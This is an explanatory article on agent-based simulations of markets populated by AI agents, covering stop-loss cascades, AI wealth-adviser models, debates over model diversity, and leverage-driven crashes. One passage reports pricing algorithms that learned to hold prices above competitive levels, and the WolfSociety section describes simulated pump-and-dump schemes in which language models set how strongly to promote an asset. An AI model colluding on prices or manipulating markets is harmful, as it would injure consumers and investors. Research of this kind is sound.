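# Agent-based models of economies and societies populated by AI agents

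## What is an agent-based model, and how can AI agents populate one?

An agent-based model (ABM) is a computer simulation of many separate decision-makers whose actions affect one another. Each follows a rule that determines what it does based on what it observes, and the modeller runs the simulation to see what results. Ecologists use ABMs to study forests and fish stocks, epidemiologists to study influenza and Covid-19, and engineers to study traffic jams. Economists use them to study markets, banks and whole economies, although the method has never become mainstream in economics.

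Researchers now also fill these models with AI agents, which are software systems, mostly built on large language models, that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Much of this work is motivated by concern about collective failures, harmful outcomes of the whole population that nobody could predict from any one agent's behaviour. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents that trade and negotiate with one another to form their own economic layer, operating too fast for humans to oversee. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers commonly attribute to automated trading algorithms. Nobody can rehearse such an event in the real economy, and simulation is one of the few substitutes, so it matters how far simulations can be trusted.

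### The parts of a model

An agent is a piece of software that stands for a person, a firm, a bank or an AI system. Its state is the data it carries, such as its cash and holdings. Its behaviour rule can be very specific. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, give the example of a firm that cuts prices by 5% whenever its inventory exceeds a target. Agents can interact directly, as when two of them trade, or indirectly, as when one agent's sale moves a price that another agent watches. A time step is one round of observing and acting, and the modeller decides whether agents act all at once or in turn.

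A run is one execution of the simulation from start to finish. Most models include some chance, and the computer generates the random draws with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed and starting conditions give exactly the same run. To learn what usually happens, the modeller runs the simulation with many seeds and studies how the results vary across this set of runs, called an ensemble.

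Economists usually write equations for what buyers and sellers want, add an equilibrium condition (such as supply equals demand, or nobody could gain by acting differently) and solve for the prices that satisfy it. The solution doesn't necessarily show how a market would reach those prices, or whether it would. In an ABM, the modeller doesn't impose an equilibrium condition. The population may settle near an equilibrium, keep fluctuating or collapse, depending on the agents' rules and interactions.

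Axtell and Farmer illustrate the difference with a simulated market for a single good. Buyers pay no more than the good is worth to them, and sellers try to cover their costs. These two restrictions can be enough to produce a fairly efficient market. The quantity traded varies from run to run, clustering near the point where the textbook supply and demand curves cross, so a set of runs shows the variation in outcomes as well as their central tendency.

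The drawback of this freedom is that each run covers only one case. Axtell and Farmer call a run a "sufficiency theorem" because it shows that if agents start in given states and follow given rules, they end in a particular state after a certain number of interactions. More runs cover more cases, but they cannot establish that other rules would have led to a different result, or that real agents follow the model's rules.

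### Origins

The best-known early ABM was run by hand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 208 squares. A counter was content if at least half its neighbours on the surrounding squares were of its own kind. At the start 43 counters were discontented, and the average share of like neighbours was 53% for one kind and 46% for the other. Schelling moved each discontented counter to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and continued until all were content. In one resulting pattern the shares had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths, though the rule required only half. Moving the counters in a different order gave a different map with the same strong clustering. The social scientist James Sakoda had devised a checkerboard model of social interaction earlier (Santa Fe Institute, *Agent-Based Modeling*,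 an illustrated history), but Schelling's version got the credit.

Economists had been simulating individual households on computers since the late 1950s, though the hardware and software were barely adequate. The method took its present form from the late 1980s, notably at the Santa Fe Institute, where economists, physicists and computer scientists met and where an artificial stock market became one of the standard early examples. In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, a model in which agents with different needs move around a grid gathering resources. The agents trade at prices they agree locally, with no central auctioneer, and in some versions they also migrate, fight and spread diseases. This kind of work became known as agent-based computational economics. Its researchers aimed to produce familiar economic patterns from the interactions of individual agents,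 whereas earlier theory had assumed those patterns.

### A market small enough to work by hand

Ten trading agents hold the same asset. Each has a stop-loss rule, an instruction to sell once the loss reaches a set level: 1% for the first agent, 2% for the second, and so on up to 10%. Every sale lowers the price by another *k*% of its original level. An agent's state is whether it has sold, and the agents interact only through the price. An outside event then lowers the price by 1%.

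| Sales so far | Next agent sells at | Loss if *k* = 1 | Loss if *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1%: sells | 1%: sells |
| 1 | 2% | 2%: sells | 1.9%: holds |
| 2 | 3% | 3%: sells | |
| … | … | … | |
| 9 | 10% | 10%: sells | |
| 10 | none left | 11% | |

With *k* = 1, each sale raises the loss exactly to the next agent's limit, so all ten agents sell and a 1% shock ends as an 11% loss. With *k* = 0.9, the first sale raises the loss to 1.9%, just short of the second agent's limit, and the selling stops. After a 1% shock and *n* sales, the loss is 1 + *nk* percent and the next limit is *n* + 1 percent, so the selling continues only if *k* is at least 1. The size of the shock also matters. With *k* = 0.9, the selling stops after six sales if the shock is 1.5%, but all ten agents sell if it is 2%.

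No agent here wants a crash, and the ten rules are identical in both cases. The difference is a property of the market. The mix of agents can matter just as much. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows this with a model of the same structure. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 riot. If the person who needs to see one rioter is replaced by a second person who needs to see two, only one person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concluded that inferring individual dispositions from collective outcomes is hazardous. He also gave a formula for the final number of rioters, which shows that a simple enough ABM can sometimes be solved without simulation. This is usually not possible when agents behave in more complex ways.

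The stop-loss market has no randomness yet. Suppose each agent independently draws its limit at random from the ten whole percentages, so that one seed fixes one set of ten limits. There are ten billion equally likely sets, and we can count their outcomes exactly instead of running a very large ensemble. After a 1% shock with *k* = 1, all ten agents sell in 23.6% of cases, none sells in 34.9%, and some but not all sell in the rest. With *k* = 0.9, the share of complete sell-offs drops to 3.9%. The jump from a certain crash to no crash therefore came from the even spacing of the limits, and a modeller who looked only at the evenly spaced version would greatly overestimate the effect of a small change in *k*.

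### Three decision engines

The stop-loss agents could stand for AI systems, but they are not intelligent. An agent's decision engine is whatever produces its choices, and modellers of AI populations use three kinds.

The cheapest way to represent an AI system is with a hand-written rule. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, uses no language model to simulate AI advisers that manage many clients' savings. Each adviser's view of future returns is a weighted sum of a random term common to all AI models, one for its provider, one for its client, and a tendency to extrapolate recent returns. The model adds automatic risk rules. For example, some advisers halve a client's exposure once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. Although only the weights and the choice of rules represent AI, this approach gives the modeller control. Kohli uses separate streams of random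 numbers for prices, clients, views and conversations, so two runs that differ in one safeguard have the same underlying price paths and clients, and any difference in the outcome comes from the safeguard.

Reinforcement learning leaves the rule to training. The agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and the modeller specifies only what it can observe, what it can do and what counts as reward. In Q-learning, a simple and common version, the agent keeps a table with one number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each situation *s* and action *a*, its running estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there and choosing well afterwards. After each action it updates the entry:

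new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α · [*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, ·)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and max *Q*(*s*′, ·) is the highest entry for that situation. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a trading agent rates "hold at a 3% loss" at −2. It holds, loses another point (*r* = −1) and reaches a situation whose highest entry is −3. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is −2.17, so holding now looks slightly worse. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries another at random. After many rounds, it may learn a stop-loss rule that nobody programmed.

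An agent that learns may also acquire habits that nobody wanted. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which pricing algorithms that learned independently settled on prices above the competitive level. One suggested cause is that the algorithms explored too little and discarded strategies too early. If so, a modeller who sets how much agents explore is making an assumption about their behaviour, just as if they had written a rule by hand.

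The third engine is a language model that the simulation calls at each decision. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) puts such traders into a market for one asset whose true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 and later falls to 90. In each of 100 rounds, the traders receive the state of the market and submit orders. The price then moves in proportion to purchases minus sales, divided by the number of traders. The other traders are noise traders, which buy and sell at random, and the researchers vary the mix. The behaviour rule lies in the trained network and the prompt rather than in the code, so rewording the prompt can change it.

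Calling a language model is slow and expensive, which limits both the number of agents in a simulation and the number of times it can be run. According to *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), such simulations typically have a few hundred or a thousand agents, and few have more than a million. Ross and colleagues ran each condition with three to five random seeds. Kohli used equations instead of language models and could simulate 240 differently configured economies for five years each. Setting the seed also no longer always makes a run reproducible, because a commercial language model may give different answers to the same prompt.

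### Stand-ins for people, or the thing itself

A language model can be used in a simulated market for two different reasons, which are easily confused. The first is to stand in for a person. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites the "Generative Agents" experiments, in which agents in a sandbox world formed memories, made plans and cooperated in ordinary language, behaviour that is hard to write down as rules in advance. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a simulated economy from 2024 whose language-model households reproduced macroeconomic patterns more realistically than rule-based or learning agents.

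AI agents used for that purpose should be judged by how closely they behave like people. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* argues that an agent can substitute for an individual only if it reflects that individual's preferences, beliefs and ways of thinking, and that resembling the average human is not enough. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic double-auction experiments, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, with language models in place of the human subjects. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than with people, or did not approach it at all. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models instead priced assets close to their true value, with smaller bubbles than human traders produce. Both results count against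 using the models as stand-ins for people, since even the models that traded better than humans did not behave like them.

If the question is what happens when language models themselves trade, slow convergence is a finding about future markets rather than a failure. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) takes this second view of AI shopping assistants and studies them "as the object of analysis in their own right". So do Struski and colleagues, who ask whether a market mechanism designed for humans works for AI agents. The reverse mistake would be to take a well-tested model of human traders and relabel them as AI. Hadfield and Koh warn against this because even slight differences between human and AI behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to one another.

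The change of aim also changes how modellers can gather evidence. They have to infer human traders' rules from surveys, laboratory games and trading records. They can routinely put an AI agent through the same crash a thousand times, clearing its memory before each run, which is impossible with a human trader. Hadfield and Koh add that such experiments cost less than those with people, can run at scale, and can use stakes that mirror the real ones, whereas a laboratory can seldom offer human subjects more than small sums.

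Ross and colleagues did this before they simulated anything. They gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, sampled each model five times per scenario, and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining variation was correlated across models, so averaging over more models reduces its variance only to 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. Kohli's equations use this ratio, 0.48, as the share of variation that AI models from different providers have in common. Researchers modeling human investors would usually have to estimate this share indirectly or guess it.

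Direct questioning has limits. An answer holds for the version of the AI model that gave it, and companies replace versions quickly. A bare scenario may also leave out a deployed agent's memory, tools and hidden instructions. And some of the information an agent-based model needs is not in the agents. In the stop-loss market, an experimenter could find the ten limits by showing each AI trader a loss of 1%, then 2%, then 3%, and recording where it sells. But only data on the market itself can supply *k*, which determined whether one agent sold or all ten.

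## What collective failures of AI agents have such models predicted?

Models of AI populations have predicted that automated advisers could sell the whole market at once, that traders who share false information could push prices away from true value, and that a few manipulators could draw a whole community of traders into a scheme. Following one model from its equations to its advice helps show where such predictions come from. Kohli's simulation of AI wealth advisers is a good example because the paper gives the equations in full and compares safeguards in runs that are otherwise identical.

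### One trading day for an AI adviser

The model has 20 stocks, cash and a few thousand clients. Each client has an AI adviser that runs on one of a handful of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that companies build products on. Each time step is one trading day, and every adviser follows the same four steps.

1. **Perception.** The adviser forms its view, an expected return for each stock, as the weighted sum described in the previous section.
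2. **Allocation.** Each client has a fixed long-run share of wealth in stocks, between 30% and 90%. The adviser shifts money towards the stocks it rates highly, but updates this plan only when the client talks to it. Clients talk to their advisers more often after large market moves.
3. **Risk check.** This step runs every day for every client, with or without a conversation. Half of the advisers have a volatility target, so if a portfolio's recent volatility is twice the target, they halve its stock holdings. Separately, 30% of advisers follow the drawdown rule mentioned earlier (a halving after a 15% fall) and restore the holdings once the loss has shrunk to 7.5%.
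4. **Execution.** If actual holdings differ from the new plan by more than half a percentage point, the adviser closes the gap the same day.

The orders then move prices. For each stock, Kohli uses two equations:

*F*ₜ = (1 − ψ) · *F*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

*d*ₜ = *Y* · σₜ · sign(*F*ₜ) · √|*F*ₜ|

Here *q* is the advisers' net buying that day, as a fraction of the stock's normal daily volume, and *F* is the backlog of buying or selling that other investors have not yet absorbed. With ψ = 0.05, 5% of the backlog disappears each day. The result *d* is how far the advisers have pushed the price from where it would otherwise be. It depends on the stock's recent daily volatility σ and a scaling constant *Y*, which is 1 in the baseline. The day's return is the return without advisers plus the change in *d*. Kohli draws the returns without advisers in blocks of consecutive days from the 1990–2022 history of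 20 large US companies, so that volatile days still come in clusters.

Suppose a stock's daily volatility is 1%. If the advisers sell 16% of a normal day's volume, the price falls by 0.4%. If they sell four times as much, it falls only twice as far, by 0.8%. But if volatility has risen to 3%, selling 16% of volume lowers the price by 1.2%. Because the price drop grows with the square root of the volume sold, a cascade weakens as it grows, unless rising volatility offsets this.

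In the stop-loss market of the previous section, every sale moved the price by the same *k*, so a cascade never weakened. Kohli derives a smoother version of that result. If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further κ percent, an initial fall of 1% grows to 1/(1 − κ) percent. This is 2% for κ = 0.5, 20% for κ = 0.95, and unlimited once κ reaches 1. With the square-root equation, κ shrinks as the backlog grows, and Kohli found no runaway collapse in the baseline model when the advisers held from 1% to 15% of the market. But the margin of safety depends on how other investors behave. When Kohli made them withdraw more sharply in a crisis, one of three simulated economies collapsed.

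### A market of two investors

The advisers can act alike for three reasons. They share data and risk formulas, so one volatile week can push thousands of portfolios past their targets. They share foundation models, which makes their views similar. Their automation is also synchronised, because risk checks run daily, trades go through at once, and client conversations bunch together after market moves.

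Kohli summarises the similarity of views as an effective number of independent decision-makers: how many unrelated investors would produce the same variation in average demand. Let *h* be the share of a view's variation that is specific to the client, and ρ the share of the remainder that is common to all AI models. Let *H* be the probability that two random clients have the same provider, which equals the sum of the squared market shares. The views of two clients with the same provider have a correlation of 1 − *h*. With different providers, the correlation is (1 − *h*)ρ. Averaging over all pairs gives (1 − *h*)(ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*), and with many clients the effective number approaches the inverse of that average:

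1 / [(1 − *h*)(ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*)]

In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which gives *H* = 0.66. With ρ = 0.48 and *h* = 0.4, the average correlation is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49, and the effective number is about 2.0. Adding clients doesn't raise that number. Dividing the market among a vast number of tiny providers would reduce *H* to 0, but the effective number would rise only to 1/(0.6 × 0.48), or about 3.5, because the part of the correlation common to all AI models would remain.

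The figure of two investors depends on setting *h* to 0.4. Kohli gives no source for this value and varies it from 0.2 to 0.9 in other runs. Over that range, with the other values unchanged, the formula gives between 1.5 and 12 investors.

### What happened in the simulations

Kohli mainly measures how large a fall the advisers cause in a bad week, defined as the five-day fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. At current provider shares, Kohli found that this fall grows from 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when the advisers hold 1% of the market to 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. Doubling the advisers' share increases the fall by about 39%. This growth rate comes largely from the square-root law in the model's price equation, which alone would give 41%.

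The speed of the advisers also matters. A conventional automated adviser with the same views, which reviewed clients once every 21 trading days on a staggered schedule, caused losses roughly half to two-thirds as large. The market's ordinary volatility hardly changed, from 19.5% a year without AI advisers to 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the danger.

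Kohli then tested safeguards with the advisers' share at 5%. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones had no detectable effect on the bad-week loss (+0.2%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points). Spreading trades over five days cut the loss by 24%, capping the advisers' daily trading cut it by 35%, and giving the advisers different volatility targets and loss limits cut it by 52%. Together, these three measures, which spread out or limit automated selling, cut the loss by 63% with no measurable cost to clients. Adding random noise to each adviser's views raised the loss by 12% at the highest setting, where clients' portfolios turned over 11 times a year.

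The best safeguard depends on the selling rule. With volatility targets, varying the settings cut losses by 65%, while slower trading cut losses by 19%. With drawdown rules, slower trading cut losses by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. A simplified version of Kohli's theory had predicted the opposite. The difference arises partly because most of the volatility that triggers selling comes from the market itself, which slower trading by the advisers cannot change.

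Provider diversity made so little difference because advisers' views mostly lead them to move money between stocks. An adviser that prefers stock A to stock B buys A and sells B, and these trades roughly cancel in the index even if every adviser agrees. The risk rules, by contrast, make many advisers sell everything at once.

Because price impact grows with the square root of the backlog, similar views also slightly protect the index. Suppose shared views have left a backlog of purchases in A and an equal backlog of sales in B, each worth half a day's volume. If the risk rules then trigger sales of another 10% of a day's volume in both, each price falls by about 0.07 daily standard deviations, compared with 0.32 without the backlogs. This benefit depends on the shape of the price equation and mostly disappeared when Kohli made impact proportional to the backlog.

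Similar views did make individual stocks swing more. When Kohli had the advisers bet more heavily on their views, extreme five-day swings relative to the index grew from 327 to 445 basis points, while the bad-week loss for the index barely changed. Provider diversity also limited the damage when a single provider failed. Kohli fed five days of false, pessimistic information to one provider's advisers. The index fell by 105 basis points if that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 19 if it was one of ten equal providers. If the false information reached every provider, the index fell by about 125 basis points however clients were divided among them.

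Finally, Kohli replayed seven past market falls with the advisers added. With 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.58 percentage points, from 39.7% to roughly 48%, and the falls of 1998 and 2011 by 2.53 and 1.78 points. In 2008 and 2022 the final low was no deeper, because the advisers sold early and bought back before the bottom. These replays hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. In a real crash, some investors would have bought at the lower prices and others might have sold ahead of the advisers, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

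### Measured views, assumed selling

The model uses a good deal of real data, but the data do not cover all its parts equally.

| Input | Baseline value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns without advisers | 20 US stocks, 1990–2022 | Measured |
| Provider shares | 80.5% for the largest | Measured, from chatbot use |
| Views common to all AI models, ρ | 0.48 | Measured by Ross and colleagues in trading scenarios |
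| Price impact | Square root of the backlog | Regularity in trading data |
| Client-specific share of views, *h* | 0.4 | Assumed |
| Advisers with a volatility target | 50% | Assumed |
| Advisers with a drawdown rule | 30% | Assumed |
| Speed of trading | Same day | Assumed |
| Daily chance of a client conversation | 10%, higher after large moves | Direction from research on investors, size assumed |
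| Advisers' share of the market | 5% | Scenario |

The measurements are most informative about AI advisers' judgments, but the headline results depend mostly on the advisers' selling rules, for which Kohli chose the values. Similar rules were in use before the crash of October 1987, when formulas known as portfolio insurance, which sold as prices fell, governed $60–90 billion of shares. This precedent makes mass automated selling plausible, but it doesn't show how many AI advisers will have such rules or how similar their settings will be. Kohli acknowledges that data on AI advisers' trading at scale do not yet exist.

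The ranking of safeguards is more reliable than the size of the losses. Kohli retested the combined safeguards under 14 alternative assumptions, and the reduction stayed between 59% and 70%. He changed one assumption at a time, whereas a global sensitivity analysis would vary them together.

Kohli used data from the first half of each run of the 240 differently configured economies to forecast bad-week losses in the second half. An index combining the advisers' total trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in these losses across economies held back for testing. Provider concentration explained none of it. This is good evidence about what matters inside the model, but all 240 economies share its basic structure, including the link between views and orders.

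### Does model diversity protect markets?

Other researchers treat shared AI models as the main danger and give the opposite advice. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, describe trading agents that first turn market data into a set of features, called a representation, and then weigh those features to forecast the next return. Two agents with the same representation can make different forecasts if they weigh the features differently. Qiu and Han worry that such agents look diverse in calm times but miss the same warning signs in a crisis.

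The failure would build up slowly. Agents with similar representations tend to forecast in the same direction, so prices move in smooth trends and measured volatility drops. Agents then take larger positions. Leaving trading costs aside, an agent's position in this model equals its forecast return divided by the product of its risk aversion and the square of volatility, so halving volatility quadruples the position. When a shock arrives, volatility jumps and many agents have to cut oversized positions at the same time.

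Qiu and Han expect the danger to rise sharply once agents' representations become similar enough, well before they are identical. To test this, they propose comparing two populations with equally varied forecasts in calm times, but with more similar representations in one than in the other. Their draft describes the model and the experiments but reports no simulation results, so both the threshold and the advice to preserve diversity remain hypotheses. They prove an upper limit on how far two agents' forecasts can differ, and this limit falls as the agents' representations converge. But actual disagreement may be well below the limit, so a lower limit doesn't necessarily mean less disagreement.

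Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue from proofs instead of a simulated market. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though they write in a personal capacity. In their basic case, each agent's harm is the sum of its own random errors and a shared shock of size *M*, which strikes with probability *p*. As the number of agents grows, their separate errors average out to a constant μ, but the shared shock remains. The average harm in the worst 1 − τ of cases then approaches

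*M* · *p* / (1 − τ) + μ

provided *p* is no larger than 1 − τ. Say a fault in a shared model costs each agent 100 and occurs 1% of the time. It adds only 1 to the average loss, but it adds 20 to the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, whether there are a thousand agents or a million. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. They describe their numbers as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts".

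The advice conflicts because the models make different assumptions about how agents' views become orders. Qiu and Han's market has only one risky asset, so agents that share a pessimistic forecast can only sell. Nagaraj and Lee's basic case has no orders or prices, and it assumes that the shared fault harms the agents directly. In Kohli's market, agents that share a preference for one stock sell another to buy it, so the index hardly moves.

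Kohli's experiment with false information supports this explanation. In it, the advisers became pessimistic about returns in general, their views led to market-wide selling, and diversity reduced the damage as long as only one provider was at fault. Kohli's model therefore shows only that diversity does little against a sell-off driven by risk rules, provided the advisers' shared opinions are mostly about which stocks to own. If AI advisers tend to agree on whether to own stocks at all, the case for diversity is much stronger. An experimenter could test which kind of agreement is more common by having many AI models choose among several stocks and cash, then measuring how much of their agreement concerns the total amount in stocks.

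Ross and colleagues showed this danger in trading experiments with real language models, but again with one asset. Adding AI traders to a market of random traders at first improved prices, because the AI traders were right about the asset's value. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight comments, which falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of random traders alone. The share of AI traders' orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the AI model.

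Each of these markets contained only one AI model at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture would have done better. There is some reason to doubt it, because in the separate comparison of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, and that sharing a provider made no significant difference to their similarity. Using models from more providers may therefore not make their views much less similar, even where shared views are dangerous. However, that comparison covers only 21 pairs of models.

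Part of Nagaraj and Lee's own work also weakens the case for relying on diversity. They prove that agents with no model in common can still fail together if they copy one another more under stress. Suppose each agent's own errors average 1, and it adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm. The population's average harm is then 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 in calm periods to 0.6 in a crisis, average harm doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 for every agent at once, without any shared fault. The danger comes from a common reaction to stress, much as it does with Kohli's volatility targets. As a remedy, Nagaraj and Lee propose dividing agents into separate groups that do not react to one another.

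Some work combines the two positions. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes that varied models improve pricing and that tightly linked execution increases herding, but leaves both claims for others to test. More simulations will not settle the matter if they assume what is in dispute. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, simulates a market of 500 institutions and 1,000 random traders in which AI agents receive correlated signals and humans receive independent ones. The model shows what follows from that similarity among AI agents, but not whether real AI agents are similar.

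### How many harmful agents does a collapse take?

Some predicted failures depend more on conversation than on prices. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates communities of 100 to 2,000 agents that exchange messages over a social network and trade for 30 days. In the main scenario, a harmful minority runs a pump-and-dump scheme, buying an asset, promoting it to the others, and selling once they have bought. A run counts as a collapse if, on any day, the harmful messages have spread widely and either the price or the market's liquidity is badly distorted.

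They then looked for the share of harmful agents at which half the runs collapse. For comparison, they also ran a much simpler model, a network version of Granovetter's model of rioters, in which an agent becomes active once enough of its neighbours are active.

| Population | Harmful share for a 50% chance of collapse | Harmful agents | Share in the simple model | Agents in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
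| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 | 0.75% | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 | 0.2% | 4 |

In *WolfSociety*, larger communities collapse at a smaller share of harmful agents, although the number required still rises. On the fitted curve, it takes about six times as many harmful agents to collapse a population ten times as large. Zhang and colleagues also found that a fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in larger populations, whether or not the market's liquidity grew with the population.

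These percentages vary with the type of manipulation, so they are not general safety limits. When Zhang and colleagues simulated influencers who promote an asset while secretly selling it, collapse became common when the share of harmful agents was between 0.3% and 1%. For spoofing, in which traders display orders they intend to cancel, the range was 10% to 15%. Fake trading between colluding accounts caused no collapse at any share they tried, up to 12%.

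Language models make very few of the decisions. At most five agents in a population of 100 use one, and at most ten in a population of 2,000. Every five days, the language model chooses a few general settings, such as how strongly to promote the asset or how much risk to take, and ordinary code turns them into messages and trades. All the other agents follow hand-written rules for roles such as trend-follower or cautious investor. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language models, the share of harmful agents needed for collapse still fell, from 4.75% at 100 agents to 3.0% at 1,000. They ran only six seeds per condition, too few to rule out a flat trend. The share also fell with population size when they tried five other language models, which is unsurprising because language models control so few agents.

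The market has little influence on when collapse occurs. When Zhang and colleagues hid the manipulation's effects on prices from the agents, the harmful share needed for collapse barely changed. When they stopped harmful messages from travelling beyond their first recipients, the chance of collapse stayed below 50% at every share they tested. Doubling the average number of connections lowered the required share by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents more inclined to follow others had no clear effect. The main result is therefore about how far messages travel through a network of mostly rule-following agents. In the simple model, which has no market or language models, the required share of harmful agents also falls and their required number also rises as the population grows, so neither is necessary for the pattern. But between 100 and 2,000 agents, the required share falls by about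 half in *WolfSociety* and by almost nine-tenths in the simple model.

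## What did financial models built after 2008 achieve?

Banks and funds followed automatic selling rules long before AI advisers existed. Researchers have simulated this behavior since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and have used their models to explain how ordinary loan contracts can turn a small price fall into a crash and how fast algorithms can briefly leave a market without buyers. Central banks adopted some of these models, but mostly for a narrow set of questions.

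### Why the crisis opened the door

Before the crisis, central banks relied mainly on two kinds of economic model. Econometric models are statistical equations that researchers fit to past data. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models calculate how forward-looking households and firms would respond to random shocks in an economy where supply matches demand. Farmer and Foley (2009) argued in *The economy needs agent-based modelling* that both kinds fail in a crisis. Econometric models forecast well only while the economy behaves much as it did before. The DSGE models of the time left out banks and derivatives because including them made the equations too hard to solve. In 2006 the US Federal Reserve used its econometric model to estimate the effect of a 20% fall in house prices. According to INET's *Macroeconomics from the bottom up*, the model predicted little effect.

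In the 1970s the leading econometric models suggested that higher inflation would bring more jobs, but the United States got high inflation and high unemployment together. Robert Lucas and others explained that people had learned to expect inflation and changed their behaviour, so the old statistical relationships broke down. Economists then built their models on rational expectations, the assumption that people use all available information and make no systematic forecasting errors. Farmer and Foley accepted that people adapt, but objected that the new mathematics forced modellers to leave out most of the real economy. They proposed ABMs to include both adaptation and institutions. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, argue more mildly that equilibrium models handle leverage spirals and cascading defaults badly but remain useful for other questions.

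Some senior central bankers wanted a wider range of models too. In November 2010 Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned against relying on a single method and called for keeping DSGE models while developing others, including ABMs. Andrew Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, said in 2016 that DSGE models had been a "spectacularly poor guide" to the economy around the crisis.

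*Making a breach*, Plassard's history of ABMs at the Bank of England, shows that it took more than speeches to bring the models into the Bank. Its staff built one in 2008 and no more until 2016. Between those years, Parliament made the Bank responsible for financial stability as well as inflation, and the Bank's governor, Mark Carney, set up a data division whose recruits included a physicist with experience in simulation. Academic economists remained less interested. Sethi (2010) noted that most theorists in leading departments found such methods unfamiliar or unappealing, and that top journals rarely published work that used them.

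### How margin calls can cause a crash

Leverage is the ratio of an investor's assets to the investor's own money. A fund that has $20 million, borrows $80 million and buys $100 million of shares has a leverage of 5. Lenders usually set a maximum. If falling prices push the fund's leverage above it, the lender makes a margin call, which requires the fund to repay part of the loan, usually by selling shares.

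Suppose the maximum is 5 and the shares fall by 5%. They are now worth $95 million and the fund still owes $80 million, so its own money has shrunk to $15 million and its leverage has risen to 6.3. At a leverage of 5, the fund may hold only $75 million of shares, so it has to sell $20 million, about a fifth of its holdings. The table shows the effect of the same price fall at other leverage limits. Each fund starts with $20 million of its own and borrows as much as its lender allows.

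| Maximum leverage | Shares at the start | Debt | Own money after a 5% fall | Shares it may now hold | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20m | $0 | $19m | $19m | $0 |
| 2 | $40m | $20m | $18m | $36m | $2m |
| 5 | $100m | $80m | $15m | $75m | $20m |
| 10 | $200m | $180m | $10m | $100m | $90m |

For a maximum leverage λ and a price fall *x*, the forced sale is λ(λ − 1)*x* times the fund's starting money, so it grows roughly with the square of leverage. The sale can lower the price further. If the sale of $20 million pushes the price down another 2%, the fund has to sell another $6 million. This is the same feedback as in the stop-loss market, except that here a loan contract forces the sale.

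*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) simulates a market for one asset, built around this mechanism. Noise traders place random orders that pull the price slightly towards the asset's true value. Ten funds buy when the price is below true value, and buy more as the gap widens, until they reach their leverage limit. The funds differ only in how aggressively they respond to the gap. Outside investors move their money to funds with good recent returns. In every period, the price adjusts until demand equals the fixed supply.

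When the funds could not borrow, they made the market slightly calmer, and price changes stayed close to a normal distribution. With a maximum leverage of 10, extreme falls became much more common. The probability of a fall larger than *R* was roughly proportional to *R*^(−γ), with γ at about 2.5. For real US shares, γ is typically about 3, which the model produced at a maximum leverage of about 7.5. With γ = 3, a fall twice as large is eight times rarer, whereas under a normal distribution a fall of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of three.

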